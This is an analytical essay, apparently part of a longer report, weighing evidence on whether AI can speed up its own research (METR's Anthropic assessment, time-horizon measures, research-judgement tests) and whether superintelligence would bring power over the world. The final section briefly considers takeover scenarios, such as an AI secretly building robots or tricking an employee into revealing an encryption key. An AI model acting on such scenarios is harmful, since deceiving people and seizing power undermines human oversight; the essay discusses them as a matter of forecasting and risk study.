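Experiments also take time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that improve by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses, but each test takes just as long. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with about nine when each took one. Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work. AI research is digital, and testing new code can take seconds, but training a leading model can take three months or more.

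In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) analyses how this delay affects an explosion. He calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time. In many models, including the simple one above, any *r* over 1 leads to infinite software improvement in a finite time. With an *r* of 1.2 and a first doubling that takes six months, this would happen after about four and a half years. Ord proves that it can't happen unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation takes at least three months, there can be at most four in a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity.

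In the same example, the seventh doubling would take three months, which is how long a major training run takes now. For progress to keep accelerating after that, developers would need bigger gains from each run, shorter runs, or ways to keep improving a model without training a new one. Chan and colleagues consider all three possible but don't know how far each can go.

Ord also finds a kind of growth, left out of most models, that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, a capability score that squared itself every year would go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million, but it would be finite at every date. So sceptics are right that a true mathematical singularity is unlikely, but few if any proponents expect one, and superintelligence needs only a large, finite improvement.

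### Why today's numbers can't settle it

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop has to be to accelerate without more staff, chips or other outside help. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If *r* is 1, each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

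They then estimate the actual gain. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Measured from the start of 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was unclear, that is a fourfold gain over 16 points, or about 9% a point. This is below the threshold, and the engineers probably overstated the benefit. A twofold gain would be only 4% a point.

But the threshold depends on *r*. If *r* is 1.9, at the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the loop needs a gain of only about 8% per point. If *r* is 0.6, it needs about 26%. Both values are within the range of current estimates, so a 9% gain may or may not be enough.

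Self-reports are also weak evidence for the size of the gain. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample and the framing of the questions. The amount of code produced is hard to interpret too. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this implies researchers became more than twice as productive, if each line is as good and as concise as before, but he notes that others at METR disagree (Kwa, 2026).

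Even a perfect measurement would describe only the present. The gain per point seems to be rising because better models can take over larger parts of research, so a loop that is too weak now could become strong enough later. The loop could also weaken. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the process it is good at and then has to wait for the rest. For example, if a program already uses chips at 50% efficiency, AI can make it at most twice as fast.

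Thorstad makes the same complaint about Chalmers's argument for an explosion. Chalmers noted that small differences in ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, lead to large differences in what people design. Thorstad replies that this is a single point on a curve, from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. His objection applies equally to sceptics who take today's 9% as proof that an explosion can't happen.

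### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

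METR estimated from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would weaken the main result, but the public evidence doesn't show which is right.

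METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its 80% figure for AI's share of the speed-up is a judgement based on interviews and internal data, since nobody could run the same company without AI for comparison. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

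Outsiders can't check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them relied on redacted evidence. It added that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic gave a more cautious estimate of its AI speedup in public than in private. In August it announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*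 (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have passed the company's early warning threshold.

These findings are strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but much weaker evidence of an explosion, because the pace may have doubled only once. The speed-up happened while companies were spending far more on AI labour. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. That growth can't continue, because a share can't exceed 100%. If Anthropic did something similar, part of its acceleration may be a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, but the extrapolation assumes that the jump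 will repeat.

### A real mechanism of unknown strength

AI systems write most of Anthropic's code and have found ways to train models faster, so the claim that AI progress has no mechanism for speeding itself up is wrong. METR's best guess is that these systems caused most of the company's recent acceleration.

The claim that the mechanism is too weak to produce runaway progress could still be right. Most central estimates from past data put *r* above 1, but fixed compute could bring it below 1. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates support different conclusions about whether a shortage of chips would cap research. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the loop is below the threshold but getting stronger.

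A feedback loop that fades can still be dangerous, though sceptics sometimes treat it as harmless. If AI made research ten times faster for one year before chips or ideas ran short, that year would produce a decade of progress at the old pace. That might be enough to reach superintelligence, even without an explosion in the mathematical sense.

AI companies could do a lot to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would show directly how well one replaces the other. They also ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI. For outsiders, the simplest test is whether the pace at Anthropic keeps rising. If it rose from METR's figure of 1.9 to 4 by the end of 2027 without faster growth in chips, staff or spending on AI labour, AI progress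 would be speeding itself up. If it stayed near 2 while the models kept improving, diminishing returns would be offsetting the gains from better models.

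## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement and everyday work

Many sceptics think models will become superb at work that a computer can check and stay mediocre at work that depends on judgement. The strong form of this objection is that skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to other work at all. A weaker form is that it carries over late and unreliably, so people will still have to choose the problems and judge the results. If either form is right, the feedback loop in link 3 would be slower. The strong form would also refute link 2, because a system confined to checkable tasks could not exceed people at nearly all cognitive work.

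### Why quick checks help training so much

Reinforcement learning depends on identifying which approaches succeed more often, and that takes many attempts when the difference is small. If one approach succeeds 50% of the time and another 55%, a developer needs about 1,600 attempts with each to have a good chance of detecting the difference, by a standard statistical rule. Run one after another, those 3,200 attempts take less than an hour if each can be tested in one second, but 1,600 years if each is a research project that takes six months to judge.

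Unreliable grading increases the number of attempts needed. If a grader gives the wrong verdict 30% of the time, the measured difference between the two approaches shrinks from five percentage points to two, and the developer needs about 10,000 attempts with each. Real graders also make systematic mistakes. If an expert tends to give high marks to long, confident reports, training will produce reports like that. Slow and noisy feedback weakens developers' actual methods for the same reasons, although those methods don't compare two approaches at a time in this way.

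This explains why training works best on proofs and code, but the benefits may extend beyond them. A model that learns to break up a problem, notice a mistake or abandon a hopeless approach could use those habits on other kinds of task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress, METR's time horizon, is based mostly on checkable work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. To determine a task's length, METR pays skilled people to attempt it and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results to estimate the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

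Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula for the curve:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. A higher *α* means a more capable model, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. These horizons imply a *β* of about 0.56, so doubling the length of a task multiplied GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. Raising its success rate from 50% to 80%, which quadruples the odds, therefore required tasks less than a fifth as long. If the same curve held at higher reliability, GPT-5's 99% horizon would have been about half a minute.

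The curve falls so gradually because the time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model that fails a task will usually succeed on a second attempt.

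A two-hour time horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean that a model can do half of what an employee does in two hours. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR times are newcomers to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and an experienced member of the team might need much less. Agents did worse on messier tasks in METR's original study, and follow-up work found that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

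### How robust the trend is

METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's task suites double about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. The results were weaker where feedback is slow or unclear.

METR badly needed the new tasks. Before the update, it warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When nearly every task in a test is easy for a model, a few results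 decide the estimate, and the choice of statistical method matters more. In March, METR (2026) described correcting a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, tested how much the trend depends on METR's figures for how long people take on each task. METR treats these times as exact, although 29% of those behind the earlier chart come from experts rather than from averages of timed attempts. The analysis allowed for this uncertainty and for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

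A constant error of that size has little effect on forecasts. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at METR's pace it moves the date of any milestone by a little over four months. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the trend. For example, if METR's timed workers are more skilled on the harder tasks, those tasks will seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

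Nguyen and Fithian found that the time-horizon scale is uneven. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than two-minute tasks, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but extrapolating that growth is riskier. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's earlier data equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

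METR has also found exponential trends in fields other than software, though the horizons differ greatly between fields. A critic replies in Transformer that this is weak support because the tests in other fields share the faults of METR's software tests: many of the task times are guesses, the tasks are similarly artificial, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. The robustness checks can't resolve this complaint, because they show only that horizons on tests of this kind are growing quickly, not what a horizon means for other work.

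### Tests of research judgement

Researchers have tested judgement directly. In one part of METR's update, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's staff graded the designs. Staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which cites MIT Technology Review. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. So models have improved at designing evaluations, though not yet enough to produce designs that METR would use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

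Baig, Joren and Benton tested a different kind of judgement in *TASTE* (August 2026). They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human judges. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. Two scored near the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

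With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. Someone guessing at random would score 60% or better about once in 26 attempts, and the chance that at least one of several guessers would do so is higher. The small drop in November could therefore be chance, and the test is too small to show whether models are getting worse. It does suggest that they haven't improved at this task nearly as fast as at coding. The experts' labels are also opinions about which idea is better, and nobody carried out all 184 proposals to test them.

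Jaffe and Sherburn reached a much more favourable result in *TasteVal* (October 2026), which tests how well a model chooses experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used the computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

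The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the tasks differ in how much feedback they give. In *TasteVal*, a model proposes an experiment, sees the result and uses it to choose the next one. In *TASTE*, it has to judge an idea without trying it. METR's evaluation-design task also requires a model to anticipate what other researchers will find useful. This pattern supports the sceptics' view that models do best with quick feedback, but it also weakens their objection. Much AI research consists of running an experiment and deciding what to try next, and models are already very good at that when each experiment is cheap. *TasteVal* doesn't show that they could choose a project that will occupy fifty people for a year, when the first clear result might arrive after most of the money has been spent.

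In the first round of CRUX, expert reviewers rejected AI-written papers, which fits the same pattern. A paper needs a question worth asking as well as experiments that answer it.

### Research work inside OpenAI

Tests can only approximate real jobs, so records of how agents perform on employees' own work are especially valuable. OpenAI published such records in September and November. In the November report, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), agents succeeded on 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs models.

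In that last result, agents failed three times out of four at programming, which is supposed to be the most checkable kind of work. The code in these tasks has to work with large existing systems, meet unwritten requirements and run quickly on particular chips. Tests may check only part of this, so a coding task isn't necessarily checkable in the way that a proof is.

OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), also found that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. People still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. It is unclear from the data whether agents are bad at planning or researchers prefer to do it themselves.

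The improvement since March is nevertheless large. The odds of success on a two-to-four-hour task rose from about 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of 2.9. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, this implies nearly two doublings of the time horizon in the seven months from March to October. That is about one doubling every four months, close to METR's own trend. The estimate is rough because it uses a curve from other tasks and because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

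### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests work further from AI research. Agents attempt real freelance projects, such as animations, architectural drawings and games, and the score is how often people judge the result to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The median project took the professional about 11 hours.

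The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This improvement is the best evidence against the strong form of the objection, because no program can check whether an animation is good enough for a client.

Freelance projects are still tidier than most jobs because the client has already written a brief and gathered the files, and the work ends with a product that someone can inspect. A marketing manager's job includes finding out what the company needs, persuading colleagues and dealing with the results for years. AI companies have also bought a great deal of training material from professionals, so some of the gain may come from practice on similar projects rather than from general ability. Freelancers whose work is replaced are affected either way, but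 the difference matters for superintelligence because AI that relies on such practice would improve much more slowly at jobs that nobody has turned into training material.

### The developer trial and its follow-up

Sceptics often cite a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also cites the 19% slowdown.

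The trial remains a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them, and to measure the effect on experts working on code they know. It provides little evidence about AI in late 2026, because the programmers used models from early 2025, which had far shorter time horizons and mostly worked as assistants inside a code editor.

METR had difficulty repeating the experiment with newer tools because programmers increasingly refused to work without AI, and some withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand (METR, 2026). The new estimates showed a speed-up of about 18% for programmers from the original trial and 4% for new recruits, but neither was statistically distinguishable from no effect.

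The missing tasks probably made AI seem less useful than it was. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the programmer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no benefit. Timings also became hard to interpret, because a programmer can start several agents and work on something else while they run. So the measured slowdown is out of date, but nobody has replaced it with an equally good measurement.

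### Naam's argument that the charts are wrong

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that evidence from real work inside AI companies contradicts forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He compares the time horizons that benchmarks imply with those that OpenAI and Google report from their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmarks imply a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. The horizon in the *AI 2027* scenario is more than 110 times too high by the same measure.

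The gap is even larger for the best models that Naam estimates were available on 1 September. He gives them a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work (an internal horizon of about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, so the gap is widening. He doesn't accuse the forecasters of bad faith, since they built their models before such data existed. He wants Anthropic to publish similar records.

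The growth rate of real-world horizons matters more than the size of the gap. If they also double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which puts everyday work about 18 months behind the benchmarks. A factor of 133 puts it about two years behind. Either lag would count against the earliest forecasts but wouldn't support the view that superintelligence is decades away. But if the real-world horizon doubles only once a year, the gap grows about fivefold every year and the benchmarks become almost useless for predicting everyday work.

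### Whether Naam compares like with like

Naam addresses the criticisms that he may have chosen the wrong index, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some real tasks are impossible.

The criticism about the index is that Naam's benchmark horizons depend heavily on how he converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's units. The index has no natural unit, and a small error in the conversion grows quickly. If four points on the index equal one doubling of the horizon, a 20-point gain multiplies the horizon by 32, but if the true figure is five points, it multiplies the horizon by only 16. The 26.7-hour horizon is also beyond the 16 hours that METR could measure reliably before its update. So part of Naam's gap may be between real work and an extrapolated horizon, rather than one METR observed.

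Differences between companies explain less. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied heavily on evidence that METR could not publish, so Anthropic's internal horizon could be longer than OpenAI's. But at the growth rate METR reports, a six-month lead would only about triple the horizon. A 33-fold difference would require an 18-month lead, and results on the Remote Labor Index don't suggest a lead that large.

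Impossible tasks could explain much more. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in a broken machine, or to find an effect that isn't in the data. Suppose a model has GPT-5's curve on possible tasks, and some share of tasks at every length is impossible. This table shows how the impossible tasks change its measured horizons.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
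|---|---|---|
| None | 137 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 10% | 104 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 15% | 88 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 20% | 73 minutes | None |

When 15% of tasks are impossible, the 50% horizon falls by about a third, but the 80% horizon falls by more than four-fifths. When 20% are impossible, no task is short enough for the model to succeed 80% of the time. Possible tasks have the same effect if the model can't do them however short they are, perhaps because it lacks access to a system.

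Naam's choice of an 80% success rate therefore makes the gap look as large as possible, and it relies on the weaker of METR's two measures. METR (2026) concedes that its 80% horizons aren't fully independent of the 50% ones, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. Improving on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon. According to the analysis that fitted four growth curves to METR's data, the 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten.

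The human times may not be comparable either. METR times people new to a project, whereas OpenAI's September report used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would take, without specifying how well that person knew the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a 12-minute task there might take one to three and a half hours on METR's scale. That alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

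Other differences favour Naam. Companies report success on tasks that employees chose to give to an agent, and people don't usually delegate work they expect an agent to ruin. Part of the gap is also real, because METR found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and OpenAI has said, according to Newsroom America, that its models perform worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

The benchmarks overstate how much real work agents can do, but the factor of 33 isn't a reliable measure of the gap. The evidence on growth is mixed. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in about seven months, while its 80% horizon (the length of task completed 80% of the time) grew slowly. This could happen if models are improving quickly on most tasks but still fail at some types. In that case the remaining problem is reliability, which matters greatly for work that nobody checks.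 It matters less in research, where one success in three attempts can be valuable if someone can recognise which attempt succeeded. Recognising it takes judgement, so unreliability and weak judgement make each other worse.

### What would settle it

The strong form of the objection is hard to defend after a sixteenfold rise on the Remote Labor Index in about a year. OpenAI's task data, METR's evaluation-design results and *TASTE* give the weaker form good support, though all three describe systems that are changing fast.

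OpenAI or Google could resolve the dispute over Naam's figures with data they already have. They would need to take several hundred real tasks, remove those that turn out to be impossible, and ask both people who know the projects and people new to them to complete a sample. Running each new model on the same tasks would then show the trend unaffected by changes in what employees choose to delegate. At METR's pace, an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would grow to about two hours after a year and 20 hours after two. If it reached only 25 minutes after a year while METR's own horizons grew tenfold, Naam would be right that the famous charts are a poor guide to real work.

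Judgement takes longer to test. A research organisation could ask a model and a group of experts to choose projects from the same list of proposals, then fund both sets of choices. A year later, reviewers who didn't know who had chosen each project could compare the results. If the model's choices did at least as well across several fields, the claim that people must steer research would be hard to defend. If they did clearly worse while models kept winning at *TasteVal*, AI companies would still need people to decide which questions are worth answering.

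## Whether superhuman intelligence would bring power over the world

Even engineers who accept that AI can speed up its own development often ask how a program that produces text or code could control anything outside its computer. The strong version of this doubt about link 4 is that intelligence doesn't bring power at all, because power comes from factories, money, armies and other people's consent. A more modest version is that superior thinking would change the world, but only as fast as experiments, construction and institutions allow.

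An AI system can affect the world through ordinary means. Agents already run commands on computers, and with the right access those commands can send money, order parts, hire a contractor or operate a machine. People also act on what a program writes, as when a chemist makes a compound that a model designed. Engineers can reasonably question how much superhuman intelligence would add to these abilities, and whether anyone could stop such a system.

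### Kelly's objection to "smarter than humans"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks the phrase "smarter than humans" has no meaning. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, so minds can't be ranked on a single scale. He says nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and that a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns. Kelly expects many kinds of AI to exceed us in some ways but none to exceed us in every way, because every design involves trade-offs. He notes that no single machine beats an average person at everything, although machines as a group can beat any human physical feat. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* likewise denies that anyone can objectively measure intelligence and compare it between machines and people.

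Kelly is probably right that there is no single scale of intelligence, and the uneven abilities of current models support his view. But to gain power, an AI would need to be superior only at the relevant tasks, such as science, engineering, hacking, strategy and persuasion. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's term "savant AI", for systems that are superhuman in a few areas and far below people in others. A savant AI that excelled at breaking into computers could do enormous damage without being a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

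Kelly's comparison with machines also weakens his argument. No single machine of the Industrial Revolution could do everything a person could, but together they transformed the world and gave the countries that owned them power over those that didn't.

### What thinking can't do alone

Kelly's better argument is against "thinkism", his word for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can work out how a cell ages just by reading and thinking. Biologists need experiments, which are limited by how fast cells grow. Physicists who were 1,000 times as smart would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. Simulations help, but Kelly points out that they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and researchers then have to check whether it mattered. In astronomy it often doesn't, so a computer can calculate centuries of a planet's orbit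 in seconds, but a simulation of a living cell can leave out far less.

Understanding AI makes a similar point with Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials while looking for a good light bulb filament. If each test took a week and Edison ran them one at a time, testing them all would take 31 years. A designer whose theory ruled out 99% of the materials would finish in 16 weeks, but each test would still take a week.

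Bostrom once imagined a superintelligence secretly making tiny robots that spread across the globe. Understanding AI replies that this would take years of trial and error and extremely expensive machinery. When asked about this problem, Bostrom answered that a smarter designer could choose a structure that tolerates uncertainty, as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. Engineers do design this way, so better thinking can greatly reduce the number of tests. But it is unlikely to eliminate them for an entirely new technology, because the designer has to know which uncertainties matter.

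Other limits would apply to any mind. *The Power of Intelligence* questions the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded, and notes that any limit on a mind with unlimited computing power is also a limit on weaker ones. Chaos is a clear example. In a chaotic system, small errors in measurement grow exponentially until they ruin the forecast:

length of useful forecast = doubling time of the error × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

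If errors double every two days, measurements 1,000 times as accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and another 20 days would require a further thousandfold improvement. Clever reasoning can't replace the measurements. But controlling a system doesn't always require predicting it far ahead. A pilot keeps a plane level in unpredictable turbulence by correcting for each bump as it comes. Chaos would therefore be a bigger obstacle to a secret plan with fifty steps than to an AI that reacted faster than its opponents.

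Some problems also take too much computation to solve. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion trillion guesses a second would take about 11 million years. A superintelligence couldn't guess the key, but it might trick an employee into revealing it. Many other problems are hard only in the worst case or when the answer has to be perfect. A delivery company, for example, can use a good route even if it isn't the shortest possible.

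### How much of a drug's timeline thinking could remove

Drug development shows how these limits combine. The round numbers in the table are assumptions, not measurements. "Better thinking" means that AI designs the best molecule, plans the trials well and writes the application, while patients and regulators take as long as they do now. The last column assumes that regulators also let stages overlap, accept early signs of benefit and review results as they arrive.

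| Stage | Now | Better thinking | Better thinking and faster testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a molecule | 3 years | 3 months | 3 months |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| Trials in people | 6 years | 5 years | 2½ years |
| Regulatory review | 1 year | 9 months | 3 months |
| Total | 12 years | 7 years | 3½ years |

On these numbers, thinking alone removes about 40% of the time. Faster testing then halves what remains, which supports the call by Kapoor and colleagues for research on how to speed up testing. The Covid vaccines of 2020 fit this pattern. Moderna settled on its design within days, and trials and manufacturing then took most of a year. That was still far faster than usual, because governments paid for stages to overlap and infections were common enough for the trials to produce results quickly.

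The table leaves out the number of drugs, which could grow by a much larger factor than the time per drug shrinks. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, the same trials would produce five times as many medicines, and companies could run many more trials at once if they found enough patients and doctors. So a century of medical progress could happen in a decade even if each drug took seven years, though most of it would arrive near the end. Progress is harder to speed up when each step depends on the last. If a treatment for ageing needed five rounds of five-year trials, each based on the previous round's results, it would take 25 years however many trials ran in parallel.

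### Local knowledge, authority and rivals

Much useful knowledge isn't public. *Understanding AI* draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people, each familiar with their own circumstances. Rocket companies likewise know most about rockets, and armies are unlikely to tell a rogue AI what they know about weapons. *Understanding AI* accepts that machines may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks, but expects many AIs with different strengths instead of one that rules the world.

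This argument is good against a lone machine in a laboratory but weaker against AI that people use everywhere. Hayek's planners had to gather knowledge centrally, whereas copies of a model can work inside thousands of firms, each with access to that firm's records, because the firms want the help. Contracts and security measures may stop the copies from pooling what they learn, but those are human arrangements that could fail.

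*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, whatever the quality of his reasoning. This is a fair account of political power, but it also suggests that AI could gain power without scheming. People could hand over authority one decision at a time because the AI decides better or more cheaply. A firm that lets an AI agent approve payments has already given it a little power. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that AGI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, people would keep some control over their institutions even after delegating most of the work.

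Rivals with similar AI are another check, but how strong a check depends on link 3. If capability doubles once a year, a company with a six-month lead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. Rivals also restrain only each other, so the people in both companies could lose influence even if their AIs were evenly matched.

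### The argument of *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor bring the social limits together in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They distinguish between inventing new methods, turning them into products, deciding to adopt those products, and the wider changes that follow. In an example from Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, the invention is the language model and the product is an AI code editor. Individuals then use the editor to make simple apps, and people eventually adapt by using extremely personalised software.

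Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social transformation to take decades because each stage has its own speed limit. Factories had electric motors in the 1880s, but the large gains came only around the 1920s, after owners rearranged production around many small motors instead of one big engine.

Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment (making a technology available) from diffusion (people using it). Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. They wrote that a new technical breakthrough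 shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, so it has to be tested with figures on AI use and its effects, not with the mathematical results of 2026.

AI adoption has been steady rather than explosive. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, based on US Census Bureau surveys, shows that the share of American businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. At that pace it would take about eight more years to reach 90%, even though a single use in two weeks is enough to count. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share rose from around 30% in February to around 40% in October (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Later figures may be harder to compare, because an executive order has made the Bureau ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.

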